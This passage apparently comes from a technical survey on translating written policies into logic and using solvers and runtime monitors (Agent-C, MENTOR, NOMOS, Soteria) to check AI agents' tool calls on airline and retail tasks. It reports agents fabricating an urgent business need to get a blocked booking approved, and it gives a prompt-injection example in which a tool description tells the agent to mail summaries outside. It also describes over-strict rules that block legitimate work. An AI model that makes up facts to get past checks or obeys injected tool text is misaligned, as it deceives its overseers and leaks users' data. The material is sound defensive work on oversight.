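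Equivalences also need care when a policy has several grounds for permission. The benchmark's airline also permits cancellation when it has cancelled the flight itself. Suppose the translator adds a second equivalence, `(= allowed airlineCancelled)`. For a 30-hour booking on a cancelled flight, the first equivalence makes `allowed` false and the second makes it true. The premises are then contradictory and entail anything. All the grounds have to go into a single formula:

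$$\text{allowed} \;\Leftrightarrow\; (\text{hours}\le 24 \,\vee\, \text{airlineCancelled}) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{flown}.$$

### Looking for faults within one translation

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, present VERIMED, which translates medical device requirements into logic and runs four solver queries on the result. Most requirements have the form "if $p_i$, then $q_i$". Let $C$ be the background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative. Let $M$ be $C$ together with all the requirements, and let $M_{\setminus i}$ be $M$ without requirement $i$.

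| Query | Formula | What `unsat` means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | $M$ | the requirements contradict each other |
| Vacuousness | $C \wedge p_i$ | requirement $i$ never applies |
| Violatability | $C \wedge p_i \wedge \neg q_i$ | nothing could ever break requirement $i$ |
| Redundancy | $M_{\setminus i} \wedge p_i \wedge \neg q_i$ | the other requirements already enforce it |

An airline rule about reservations made more than two years before departure would be vacuous if the airline sells tickets only one year ahead.

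Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. The translation was consistent and had no vacuous requirements, but two were redundant. One of the redundant requirements calls for an alarm when the pressure in the venous line falls below its lower limit. Another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Its author presumably meant it as a demand on the machine, but in the formal model it is a fact, so the alarm condition can never occur. Someone could therefore use this model to prove that the machine doesn't need the alarm.

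These queries miss many errors. The two clashing equivalences for cancellations would pass the consistency query, because a 20-hour booking on a cancelled flight satisfies both. The solver finds the clash only if someone adds the 30-hour case before running it. Hall and Eiers also wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements and substituted them one at a time. Every resulting set was still consistent, even when the faulty requirement specified the opposite of the correct response to cold dialysis fluid. Comparing each faulty formula with the original exposed 63 of the 64, but someone translating a new policy has no correct original to compare against.

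### Comparing independent translations

VERIMED's test for ambiguity has the model translate the same requirement five times and compares every pair of results. Two formulas $\rho^a$ and $\rho^b$ agree if both

$$C \wedge \rho^a \wedge \neg\rho^b \qquad\text{and}\qquad C \wedge \rho^b \wedge \neg\rho^a$$

are unsatisfiable. If one of them is satisfiable, the solver returns a case that one formula permits and the other rules out. Given "within 24 hours", one translation might use `<` and another `<=`, and the solver would return a booking exactly 24 hours old.

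Twelve of the 64 hemodialysis requirements produced more than one reading. Many of the differences concerned boundaries. For instance, one requirement set a threshold for flows of 0 to 200 mL/min and another for flows of 200 to 400, so the translations disagreed at exactly 200. A language model then used such cases to rewrite the English, and after up to five rounds all translations agreed. This shows that the model reads the new text consistently, but whoever wrote the requirement still has to confirm that the model chose the intended reading.

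Another method translates a formula back into English and then into logic again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested it on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The first and last formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a language model identified the step that introduced the error, and the system repaired that step. Repairs raised the rate of equivalence to 79–86%, and to 91–95% when Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed errors in GPT-5.2's translations.

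One of the researchers also judged 25 of the initial formulas without knowing which had passed the round trip. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the law, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. A failure is therefore only a weak sign that the first translation is wrong, because a later step may have introduced the error.

The round trip is also poor at detecting omissions. If the first translation of the cancellation rule drops the condition about flown flights, the English version of that formula omits it too. The second translation then also lacks the condition, so the two formulas agree. Independent translations from the original text are better at finding this mistake, unless they all drop the condition. In some Texas rules, the back-translation also turned an exception into a positive statement, and the next step then inverted its meaning.

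MANTRA, the test generator from the section on SMT solvers, compares its checks for a task with its formal model of the manual. Anand and colleagues run two searches over traces of up to 16 tool calls. The first looks for a trace that passes all the checks but violates a tool's precondition in the model. Suppose the checks for the 30-hour reservation require only that the agent look up the booking before cancelling it. The solver would return the trace "look up, cancel", which shows that a check forbidding the cancellation is missing. The second search takes each check in turn and looks for a trace that the model permits but that check alone rejects. If it finds one, the check may be too strict.

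A language model decides which side to repair, for at most five rounds. The researchers kept 285 of the 703 generated tests in six domains, including 57 of the 80 airline tests. GPT-5.4 wrote both sides, so it could have made the same mistake in each, but the researchers inspected every test that had passed automatically and found no such case. They removed a few tests for other faults, such as requiring an exact string in an argument. Discarding more than half of the tests is acceptable for a benchmark, but an airline can't discard the parts of its policy that are hard to translate.

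### Choosing a formula that is safe to enforce

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, found that choosing the most common translation when several disagree can be dangerous. In one example, an Amazon rule requires all methods in an "API Gateway stage" (a deployed version of a web service) to have logging enabled. Let $M$ mean that the stage has at least one method and $L$ that every method in it is logged. Of ten translations, four amounted to $M \Rightarrow L$, which accepts a stage with no methods, and three amounted to $M \wedge L$, which rejects it. Amazon treats a stage without logging as a violation, so the most common translation was too permissive.

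Their alternative depends on what the formula is for. A formula that a checker enforces must be sufficient, meaning that the policy allows everything the formula accepts. A formula that other software relies on must be necessary, meaning that the policy guarantees it. For example, a refund program can safely assume that every cancelled reservation was at most 25 hours old, because this is weaker than the 24-hour rule. A checker could safely enforce a 23-hour limit, but the refund program could not safely assume one.

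The method arranges the translations by logical strength. Suppose a language model proposes three conditions for a permitted cancellation:

- A: hours < 24 and not flown
- B: hours ≤ 24 and not flown
- C: hours ≤ 24

A solver proves that A entails B and B entails C. The search for a sufficient formula starts with A, the strictest, and tries to loosen it. Loosening a formula $u$ to $v$ admits the extra cases $v \wedge \neg u$. A language model reads the policy and judges whether all these cases are acceptable. From A to B, the extra cases are unflown bookings exactly 24 hours old, which "within 24 hours" normally includes. From B to C, they are bookings that the customer has already flown, which the policy excludes, so the search stops at B.

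A second search finds the strongest necessary formula by starting with the loosest candidate and tightening it. If the two searches end at different formulas, the difference describes the unresolved cases. For the logging rule, the difference is $\neg M$, so a person has to decide whether a stage with no methods should pass.

Acar and Goldweber proved, and checked in Lean, that the result is safe to enforce if the language model never accepts a step that it should reject. Rejecting a permissible step only leaves the formula stricter than necessary. They then applied the method to 64 security rules for Amazon's cloud. For 44 of them, all the translations were equivalent. These are the results for the other 20:

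| Method | Safe | Too permissive | No formula chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by logical strength | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Most common translation | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| A language model picks the most consistent one | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| A language model judges each translation separately | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The first and last rows are for the same model, so the advantage comes from breaking the judgement into smaller questions about specific extra cases. This evidence is promising but covers only 20 cases.

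A larger study of 152 statements shows a weakness in the software, which treats the strictest translation as sufficient without checking. A language model flagged 13 results as suspect, and the researchers confirmed that three resulted from wrong judgements during the search. In the other ten, none of the available translations was sufficient. The researchers' figure of 98% safe counts those ten as cases where the method declined to answer, although the software had returned a formula. They didn't inspect the results that the model hadn't flagged, so there may be more errors.

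### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The tool in Winston and colleagues' third design is part of a commercial service that checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and SMT-LIB rules. The software then merges variables with similar descriptions and combines the rules. The customer can inspect the rules in SMT-LIB or in English generated from fixed templates, and can test them on sample questions. A solver can also generate test cases.

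To check an answer, three language models each translate it into premises $P$ and a conclusion $Q$. If the translations are not equivalent, the service by default reports the answer as ambiguous. Otherwise, a solver compares it with the policy rules $R$:

| Verdict | Condition | Example for the cancellation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | $R \wedge P$ entails $Q$ | "You booked 20 hours ago and haven't flown, so you may cancel." |
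| Invalid | $R \wedge P$ entails $\neg Q$ | "You booked 30 hours ago, so you may cancel." |
| Satisfiable | $R \wedge P$ entails neither | "You booked 20 hours ago, so you may cancel." |
| Impossible | $R$ entails $\neg P$ | the premises contradict the rules |

The examples use the rule $\text{allowed} \Leftrightarrow \text{hours}\le 24 \wedge \neg\,\text{flown}$, which allows no other grounds for cancelling. With the one-way implication, the 30-hour claim would be Satisfiable instead of Invalid. Software that acted only on Valid verdicts would still have blocked the cancellation that Winston and colleagues' checker let through.

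An and colleagues report that the service "exceeds 99% soundness". They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Their test set had 563 question-answer pairs, and they had made some of the answers incorrect by removing conditions, negating claims or merging contradictory conditions. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions. No person had corrected the translated policies.

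| Method | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Share of approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |

By this definition, a service that never approved anything would score 100%. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halved correct approvals. The service approved only 15% of the answers that deserved approval. *Prove It, Part 2*, which is written for startups, says that over 99% of the answers flagged as valid were correct, but the paper's figure, in the last column, is 94.4%.

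The low approval rate matters less if the chatbot can revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, the service rated 9% of answers Valid at first and 46% after three rounds of revision based on its feedback. These are the service's own ratings, so they don't show how many of the revised answers were correct.

Human review of the rules also helps. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of review reduced the service's wrong approvals from two to none in 62 tests and raised the share of correct answers it approved from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of the tests had answers that the service should have rejected, so a wrong-approval rate of 10% could easily have gone unnoticed. The people revising the rules also had access to about two-thirds of the tests.

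The review found an exception that the translation had missed. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage lists special circumstances such as denied boarding. The translation turned both into unconditional rules, so the case of a passenger who had been denied boarding contradicted the policy, and the service returned Impossible. Adding the exception to the first rule fixes this.

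Other problems were in the English policy itself. It offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight still qualifies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that automate some of the revision. These tools can't determine what the airline meant to promise, so someone at the airline has to clarify this before anyone can write the correct formula.

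## Checking each tool call before it runs

Once a policy exists as formulas, most designs apply them with software placed between the agent and its tools. This software checks each call the model proposes before anything changes in the booking system.

### The interception loop

Winston and colleagues built a typical checker. For the customer who booked 30 hours ago, it goes through these steps:

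1. The agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool. The checker intercepts it and reads the tool's name, its arguments and the conversation so far.
2. For each tool, an expert has listed the variables that need values and the formula to test. Cancellation needs `hours` and `flown`, and the formula is `allowed`. A tool that is always permitted has an empty list and skips the check.
3. The checker collects the values, here 30 hours and not flown, and adds them to the policy formulas.
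4. Z3 decides whether all of this is satisfiable together with `allowed`.
5. On `sat`, the call runs. On `unsat`, as here, the checker blocks the call and asks the agent to revise its plan, giving the unsatisfiable core as the reason.
6. The agent gets up to three revisions. After that, control returns to the user.

The limit in step 6 prevents endless loops and gives the customer a way out if the formulas are wrong. Step 4 is the satisfiability test, which the previous section showed to be too permissive when a rule is incomplete. Switching to the entailment test changes only that step.

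The reason in step 5 can be detailed. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that reports which argument failed which condition, along with the condition's source code. Such messages may account for part of a checker's benefit. Reddy and colleagues, whose four Python checks also return a reason, note that they can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of blocking the call.

### Where the facts come from

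Step 3 is the weak point because its output is unverified but can decide the outcome. Winston and colleagues have a language model, GPT-4o, read the conversation and fill in the values. If the customer writes "I booked it this morning" and the model extracts `hours = 6`, the solver will correctly find that a six-hour-old booking may be cancelled, but nothing has checked that the booking is six hours old. If the model extracts nothing, the satisfiability test also lets the call through, because the solver can use any value of `hours` that allows the cancellation.

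A check can instead read the database. In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives a false booking time to get a forbidden cancellation. Reddy and colleagues' check looks up the reservation rather than relying on the customer's claim. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks on, and in at most one of 16 without them. Reddy and colleagues argue that a better prompt couldn't have helped, since the model had the right rule but the wrong facts.

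Agents also make up facts. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a flight-booking tool that rejects some business-class requests with a message that an urgent business need is required. The agents often invented such a need. A checker that took the need from the tool call's arguments would have approved the booking.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, not from the agent's claims. A user's "yes" covers only one attempt to change the database, so an agent that retries after an error has to ask again. Users can lie, so the database should take priority over what they write.

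A checker needs a default for missing facts, and that default can depend on how the rule is worded. In NOMOS, "block the cancellation if the customer has flown" allows the call when there is no flight record. "Block it until the record shows that the customer has not flown" stops the same call, which is safer, although the two rules mean nearly the same thing in English.

Some facts, such as whether the customer agreed to a fee, exist only in the conversation, so a check that reads the database can miss violations that are evident only there. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of check with a language model that reads the dialogue. The language model stopped slightly more violations, but on a score that also counts legitimate requests, it brought a much smaller improvement than the database check.

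### Results on the airline tasks

Winston and colleagues ran a GPT-4.1 agent four times on each of the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*, which has 13 tools. The checker cut the share of invalid write calls from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct write calls, so some of the reduction came with a loss of useful work. Overall success rose slightly.

Consistency improved more. The benchmark measures it with pass^k, the probability that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed. As *k* rose from one to four, pass^k fell by 40% without the checker and by 26% with it.

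An invalid-call rate of 29% seems high for a system that checks every call with a solver. The language model may have extracted wrong values, or the formulas may still have been too weak. The measurement probably contributes too. The paper reports precision and recall against the write calls that the benchmark expects, so cancelling the wrong reservation would presumably count as invalid even when the rules permit it. The paper doesn't separate these causes.

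### Rules about order: Agent-C

The cancellation rule concerns one call and the current state of the database. Other rules concern what happened earlier. The retail policy in *τ-bench*, for example, requires the agent to identify the user, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system with a small language for such rules. Slightly shortened, their rule for reading an order is

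```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email = .*),
  state(exists_order(o)) == true &&
  state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The first line names the restricted call, and `True` means the rule always applies to it. The next line names the call that must have come earlier, which may have used any email address. The rest connects the two calls by requiring that the order exist and belong to the user the agent identified. Here `output(f)` is the result of the earlier call, and `state(...)` runs a read-only function on the database at the time of the check.

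Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, with $t$ and $t'$ for positions in the trace:

$$\forall t:\ \text{tool}(t)=\text{read} \Rightarrow \exists t'<t:\ \text{tool}(t')=\text{identify} \wedge \text{exists}(t) \wedge \text{owner}(t)=\text{output}(t').$$

In one test case, a customer called Sofia Li wanted to return a camera and gave her order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether output follows a policy, read the order and disclosed its details without first identifying her. In Agent-C, the proposed call would occupy position 0 of the trace. The rule requires an identification call at an earlier position, and none exists, so Z3 returns `unsat`. If the agent identifies Sofia first, that call takes position 0 and reading the order takes position 1. Then $t'=0$ satisfies the rule and the call goes ahead. If the agent has identified somebody else,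 the order's owner doesn't match the output of the identification call, and Z3 returns `unsat` again.

Under this rule, anyone who knows Sofia's email address can pass as Sofia. The printed version also covers only email, so a complete one needs an alternative for customers who give a name and postcode.

Besides `before`, the language has `after` (a later call must follow), `seq` (two calls must occur in order), `forall` and `exists`. With `after`, a rule can be unfulfilled without being broken. Agent-C therefore asks whether the trace so far, including the proposed call, has at least one continuation that satisfies all the rules:

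$$\text{trace so far} \,\wedge\, \text{rules is satisfiable}.$$

This test can catch dead ends. Suppose an airline has three rules:

- After cancelling a reservation, the agent must refund it.
- Before refunding a reservation, the agent must have verified the payment card.
- The agent must not verify a card for a reservation it has already cancelled.

An agent that cancels without having verified the card has not yet broken any rules. But it must now make a refund that it never can, so the trace and the rules are unsatisfiable together, and Agent-C rejects the cancellation. A checker that looked only for rules already broken would allow the cancellation. The test is still optimistic, because the solver also assigns the results of future calls and may include a successful identification that will fail in reality.

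When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver again. If a refund is still due, the session ends with an error. Agent-C can't make the model issue the refund, which fits Schneider's result that monitors can enforce only safety properties.

### Regenerating a rejected call

After a rejection, Agent-C tries to get a different call from the model. With open-weight models, whose token probabilities are accessible, it deletes the rejected call back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities, so Agent-C sends their models the whole prompt again. If it reaches its retry limit, it inserts a harmless call to a tool named `emit_error`, whose message describes what went wrong. On Qwen3-8B, deleting only the rejected part used 40% fewer output tokens on retail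 tasks and 54% fewer on airline tasks than sending the whole prompt again, and the agent completed more tasks of both kinds.

Kamath and colleagues prove that adding a call returned by Agent-C to a compliant trace keeps the trace compliant. The proof is short because the algorithm returns a call only after the solver returns `sat`. A timeout, which they set at two minutes, therefore blocks the call. The theorem assumes that no other process changes the tools' data between the check and the call.

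They tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of *τ-bench*, plus 17 tasks in each domain in which the user pursues a forbidden goal. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that it completed while following the policy. On ordinary tasks, the results without and with Agent-C were:

| Model | Tasks | Conformance | Utility |
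|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| | airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| | airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| | airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | retail | 23.5% → 100% | 11.3% → 42.1% |
| | airline | 34.7% → 100% | 12.0% → 39.3% |

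In the paper's headline averages, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages include the adversarial tasks, on which Sonnet did badly without the checks (24% in retail). Utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Averaging only the ordinary tasks in the table gives lower utility but gains of about three points for both models, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

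The weaker models gained most. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, since an unrestricted agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. Agent-C also had higher utility than AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, in every open-weight comparison except airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. On those tasks, AgentSpec scored 38.7% to Agent-C's 35.8%, with 79% conformance. Even with full conformance, every model solved fewer than half of the airline tasks.

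The 100% figure also depends on how accurately the formulas express the policy. The retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool itself checks who owns the card, a refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the formula.

### Guidance as well as blocking: MENTOR

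MENTOR comes from the team behind MANTRA, and it tries to help the agent finish. Its main example is a manual for business trips with three rules. The agent must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight for less than 500 km, and may book business class only for an urgent reason when economy is full. The first rule in temporal logic is

$$\neg(\text{train booked} \vee \text{flight booked})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{distance checked}.$$

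$\mathbf{W}$ ("weak until") means that no booking happens before the distance check, or at all if the check never happens. MENTOR applies the formula to each route separately, so checking Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. Another formula requires a successful booking eventually, which makes the booking an open duty from the start.

MENTOR turns these formulas into a finite graph of a two-player game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. For each point in the game, a table computed in advance marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress towards an open duty. The business-class rule concerns a call's arguments, which can take an unlimited number of values, so MENTOR handles it as an SMT constraint.

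Task descriptions and some tool results are ordinary text, which neither part can process, so a second language model, the labeler, converts them. It turns the request for a business-class trip into a record with fields for origin, destination and class, and with "urgent" set to false. It labels a reply about a 700 km journey "at least 500 km".

If the agent then immediately tries to book a train, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance. If the agent checks the distance and then tries to book a business-class flight, MENTOR blocks that call too and suggests the same call with economy class. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing before the booking has succeeded, although in the MANTRA tests it stopped enforcing this after 25 calls.

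MENTOR can give the model advice as text or by changing its token probabilities. When it changes the probabilities, it sets those of tokens that lead only to unsafe tool names to zero and raises those of tokens that lead to tools that make progress on the task. This helped Llama 3.1, a small model that often didn't follow written advice. On MANTRA, the share of tasks it got right in all five attempts rose from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

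For two commercial models with written advice, the same measure changed as follows:

| MANTRA domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Treating patients | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so a gain such as Haiku's three points in retail could be chance. Haiku's average success in a single airline run stayed at 67%. On a different benchmark's banking tasks, Qwen3-8B went from 37% to 80%.

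These results depend heavily on the labeler. In the patient domain, a Qwen3 agent solved 80% of tasks in all three attempts when GPT-4.1 did the labeling, but only 2% to 7% with five untuned open-weight labelers. Without any shield, the same agent solved 33% in all five attempts, so using MENTOR with a bad labeler was much worse than not using it. A small model that Anand and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's labels did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 Mini. In retail, however, the choice of labeler made little difference.

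MENTOR acts only on tool calls, and the MENTOR paper describes it as unsuitable for tasks that involve talking to people, so a real customer-service agent would need more than MENTOR. The paper's tests use adapted versions of the airline and retail domains from *τ²-Bench*.

### When a solver is needed

When both values are on record, the cancellation rule doesn't need a solver. A comparison and a yes-or-no test give the same answer as Z3, and the programmer can read them. Most of the enforceable rules counted in "Choosing what to verify" are this simple.

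Plain evaluation also performs well. Reddy and colleagues' Python checks raised the success rate on the 50 airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0% for gpt-4o-mini and from 61.2% to 71.6% for gpt-5.2. The cancellation check accounted for nearly all of gpt-4o-mini's gain, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Winston and colleagues used other models, so one can't compare the two systems directly, but their results don't suggest that a solver improves on an `if` statement here.

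NOMOS likewise uses a fixed set of simple tests, and each decision takes microseconds. It reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the rule about confirmations, and a more lenient reading lowers it to 36.8%.

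Even rules about the sequence of calls often need no solver. To enforce "identify the user before reading the order", a program can search the trace for an earlier identification that matches the order's owner. Sapien compiles its policies into an automaton, a machine whose state changes as calls complete, and checks each new call against the current state.

A solver is useful when something is unknown. It can find the dead end in the three refund rules, which involves calls that haven't happened yet, and it can search for a permitted alternative. MENTOR, for example, evaluates the arguments of a proposed call directly and uses Z3 to find values that the rules would allow.

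The simplest place for a check may be inside the tool. In the benchmark's retail domain, many tools already reject forbidden calls, and Reddy and colleagues' extra checks did not improve the success rate. It fell from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks. The drop could be chance, but a bug in one check had blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

### The cost of blocking

A wrong rule can make a task impossible. NOMOS's language model turned the instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. That included the two look-ups that do the authenticating, so no tool could ever run. NOMOS now automatically exempts any tool needed to satisfy the rule that blocks it, and keeps the rest of the rule. But two rules can still each block a tool needed to satisfy the other.

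Other mistakes show up only in use. A telecom company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a rule against requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without the checks. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. Replaying takes little effort, and any airline with old transcripts could do the same.

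A rule can also block attacks but be too strict for everyday work. In a prompt-injection benchmark set in a chat workspace, Yu and colleagues broadened one rule so that the agent could write only to targets the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57% to 14%, because many of those tasks require the agent to find the recipient by reading messages.

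The system also needs a rule for what happens when the checker itself fails. Reddy and colleagues let the call run if a check crashes, to avoid false refusals. Agent-C blocks the call unless the solver approves it. Blocking seems better for an irreversible refund, but it means a solver failure can stop the service.

The solver is rarely the slowest part of a system that also calls language models. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without Agent-C, 480 with it, and 494 with DynaGuard, a language-model judge. Yu and colleagues found that having a language model verify every state-changing call lengthened runs by 74%. MENTOR's written advice adds little time per call, and its labeler costs at most about 1.2 cents per task. But the version of MENTOR that changes token probabilities can make an agent take many more steps. With that version, Qwen3 proposed 14 calls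 per airline task instead of three.

Even a correct block can leave the agent stuck. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' checks repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts. In Anand and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and in five runs the agent booked nothing. DynaGuard once blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups, because it had misread the manual. MENTOR's suggestions help with the next step, and verifying a plan before the agent takes its first step can show that there is a permitted way to finish.

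## Verifying a whole plan before the first action

Suppose a customer wants to move a trip to another day. The agent books the new flight and then tries to cancel the old reservation. A runtime monitor correctly blocks the cancellation because the reservation is 30 hours old, leaving the customer with two tickets. Every call that ran complied with the policy, but the agent took its steps in the wrong order, and the monitor could act only after the agent had bought the second ticket.

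If an agent must write a plan before acting, a verifier can check every way the plan might go. Suppose the plan is to book a new flight and then cancel the old one. The customer would have two tickets if the airline refused the cancellation. If the specification forbids that outcome, the verifier rejects the plan, and the agent can write a new one that checks the old reservation before booking. The verifier doesn't need to know the reservation's age, because it checks both the case where the airline accepts the cancellation and the case where it refuses. It can also detect when a plan omits a required step, such as a refund after a cancellation.

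Agents often recover badly when a call is blocked partway through a task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on *τ-bench*, with each model also reviewing its own proposed calls. In runs with at least one blocked call, the success rate ranged from 21% on simpler tasks to almost zero on complex retail tasks. Current models probably recover more often. But Dantas and colleagues, whose main search for studies ended in May 2026, found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short stretches, and they listed the safety of whole plans among the field's main open problems.

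### Generate, verify, then execute

Meijer proposes that the model write a workflow in a fixed format, based on the user's request and a list of tools, and never call the tools directly. For "fetch and summarize my emails", the workflow fetches the mail and names the result `emails_fetched`, passes `emails_fetched` to the summarizing tool, and returns the summary. A verifier checks the workflow against the security policy, and separate software runs it only if it passes. Meijer calls this "generate, verify, then execute" and compares it to the way Java and .NET check code before running it.

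The model writes the workflow before the agent reads any email, so a malicious email can't add a step, though it can still affect the text of the summary. The workflow itself may also be unsafe, because a tool's description or the user can mislead the model. In one of Meijer's examples, the description of the mail-fetching tool includes an instruction to send summaries to an outside address. His policy bars data returned by `fetch_email` from the body of any message addressed outside the company. The verifier traces where each result goes, finds the forbidden path and rejects the workflow. A runtime monitor could block the outgoing message, but only after the agent had read the private mail.

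The plan's format has to let other software inspect the steps, which rules out a function that a verifier may only be able to run. In a talk covered by AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), Meijer therefore has the model return a program as data, along with a proof that the program is safe. He credits the idea to 1990s research on proof-carrying code. Nada Amin and other academics have written Guardians, an open-source implementation of his proposal. According to clauz3's *Guardians Synergies*, a design note for a related project, Guardians tracks data flow, enforces rules about the order of calls, and uses Z3 to check what each step requires and guarantees.

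### The files that should stay

Meijer's file example from the section on SMT solvers shows how much a plan's specification has to include. The user wants to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model plans a single call that deletes `*.txt`.

Let $F$ be the set of files before a call and $F'$ the set afterwards. The obvious postcondition for the tool, given a pattern $p$, is that every matching file is gone:

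$$\forall f\in\text{match}(p):\; f\notin F'.$$

The obvious postcondition for the plan is that the two named files are gone:

$$\text{foo.txt}\notin F' \;\wedge\; \text{bar.txt}\notin F'.$$

Both names match `*.txt`, so the verifier accepts the plan, which also deletes `notes.txt`. These postconditions also make the verifier reject the careful plan that deletes `foo.txt` and then `bar.txt`. The first call guarantees that `foo.txt` is gone, but the second guarantees only that `bar.txt` is gone, so the verifier can't rule out that `foo.txt` has come back.

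The solution is a frame condition, which specifies what must stay the same. For the tool, it is

$$\forall f\notin\text{match}(p):\; f\in F' \Leftrightarrow f\in F.$$

This repairs the careful plan, since deleting `bar.txt` can no longer affect `foo.txt`. Meijer's article prints a frame condition only for the tool, but the `*.txt` plan would still pass, because nothing in the plan's own postcondition protects `notes.txt`. The plan needs a frame condition as well:

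$$\forall f\notin\{\text{foo.txt},\text{bar.txt}\}:\; f\in F' \Leftrightarrow f\in F.$$

| Frame conditions | Delete `*.txt` | Delete `foo.txt`, then `bar.txt` |
|---|---|---|
| none | accepted | rejected |
| tool only | accepted | accepted |
| plan only | rejected | rejected |
| tool and plan | rejected | accepted |

With both conditions, the verifier rejects `*.txt` even if the folder contains only the two files, because it checks the plan against every possible folder. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the underlying difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. People who ask for a deletion rarely say that all other files should stay, so the software that writes the plan's specification should include that condition by default.

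### How Soteria checks a plan

*Soteria*, which researchers at Princeton and Snowflake released in November 2026, applies this approach to airline and retail agents. A language model first drafts formulas for the policy and a contract for each tool, which consists of its precondition and postcondition. The researchers then compare these with the policy clause by clause and correct them. This took a few hours for each benchmark. The formula for flown flights is

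$$\forall c:\text{cancel}\;\; \exists c':\text{no\_flown}.\;\; c'\prec c \,\wedge\, c'.\text{rid}=c.\text{rid} \,\wedge\, c'.\text{result}=\text{true}.$$

In words, before every cancellation $c$ there must be a call $c'$ to the tool that checks for flown flights. That call must be for the same reservation and must return that the customer has flown none of its flights.

For each request, the model writes a plan in the form of a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure and whose edges are the possible steps between them. A step can include a tool call, and it can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent may take it. The paper's example is a plan for cancelling a reservation, shown here in simplified notation:

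```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(rid)
              go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_between(resv.booked, now)
              go to CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24, go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise, go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(rid)
              go to DONE
```

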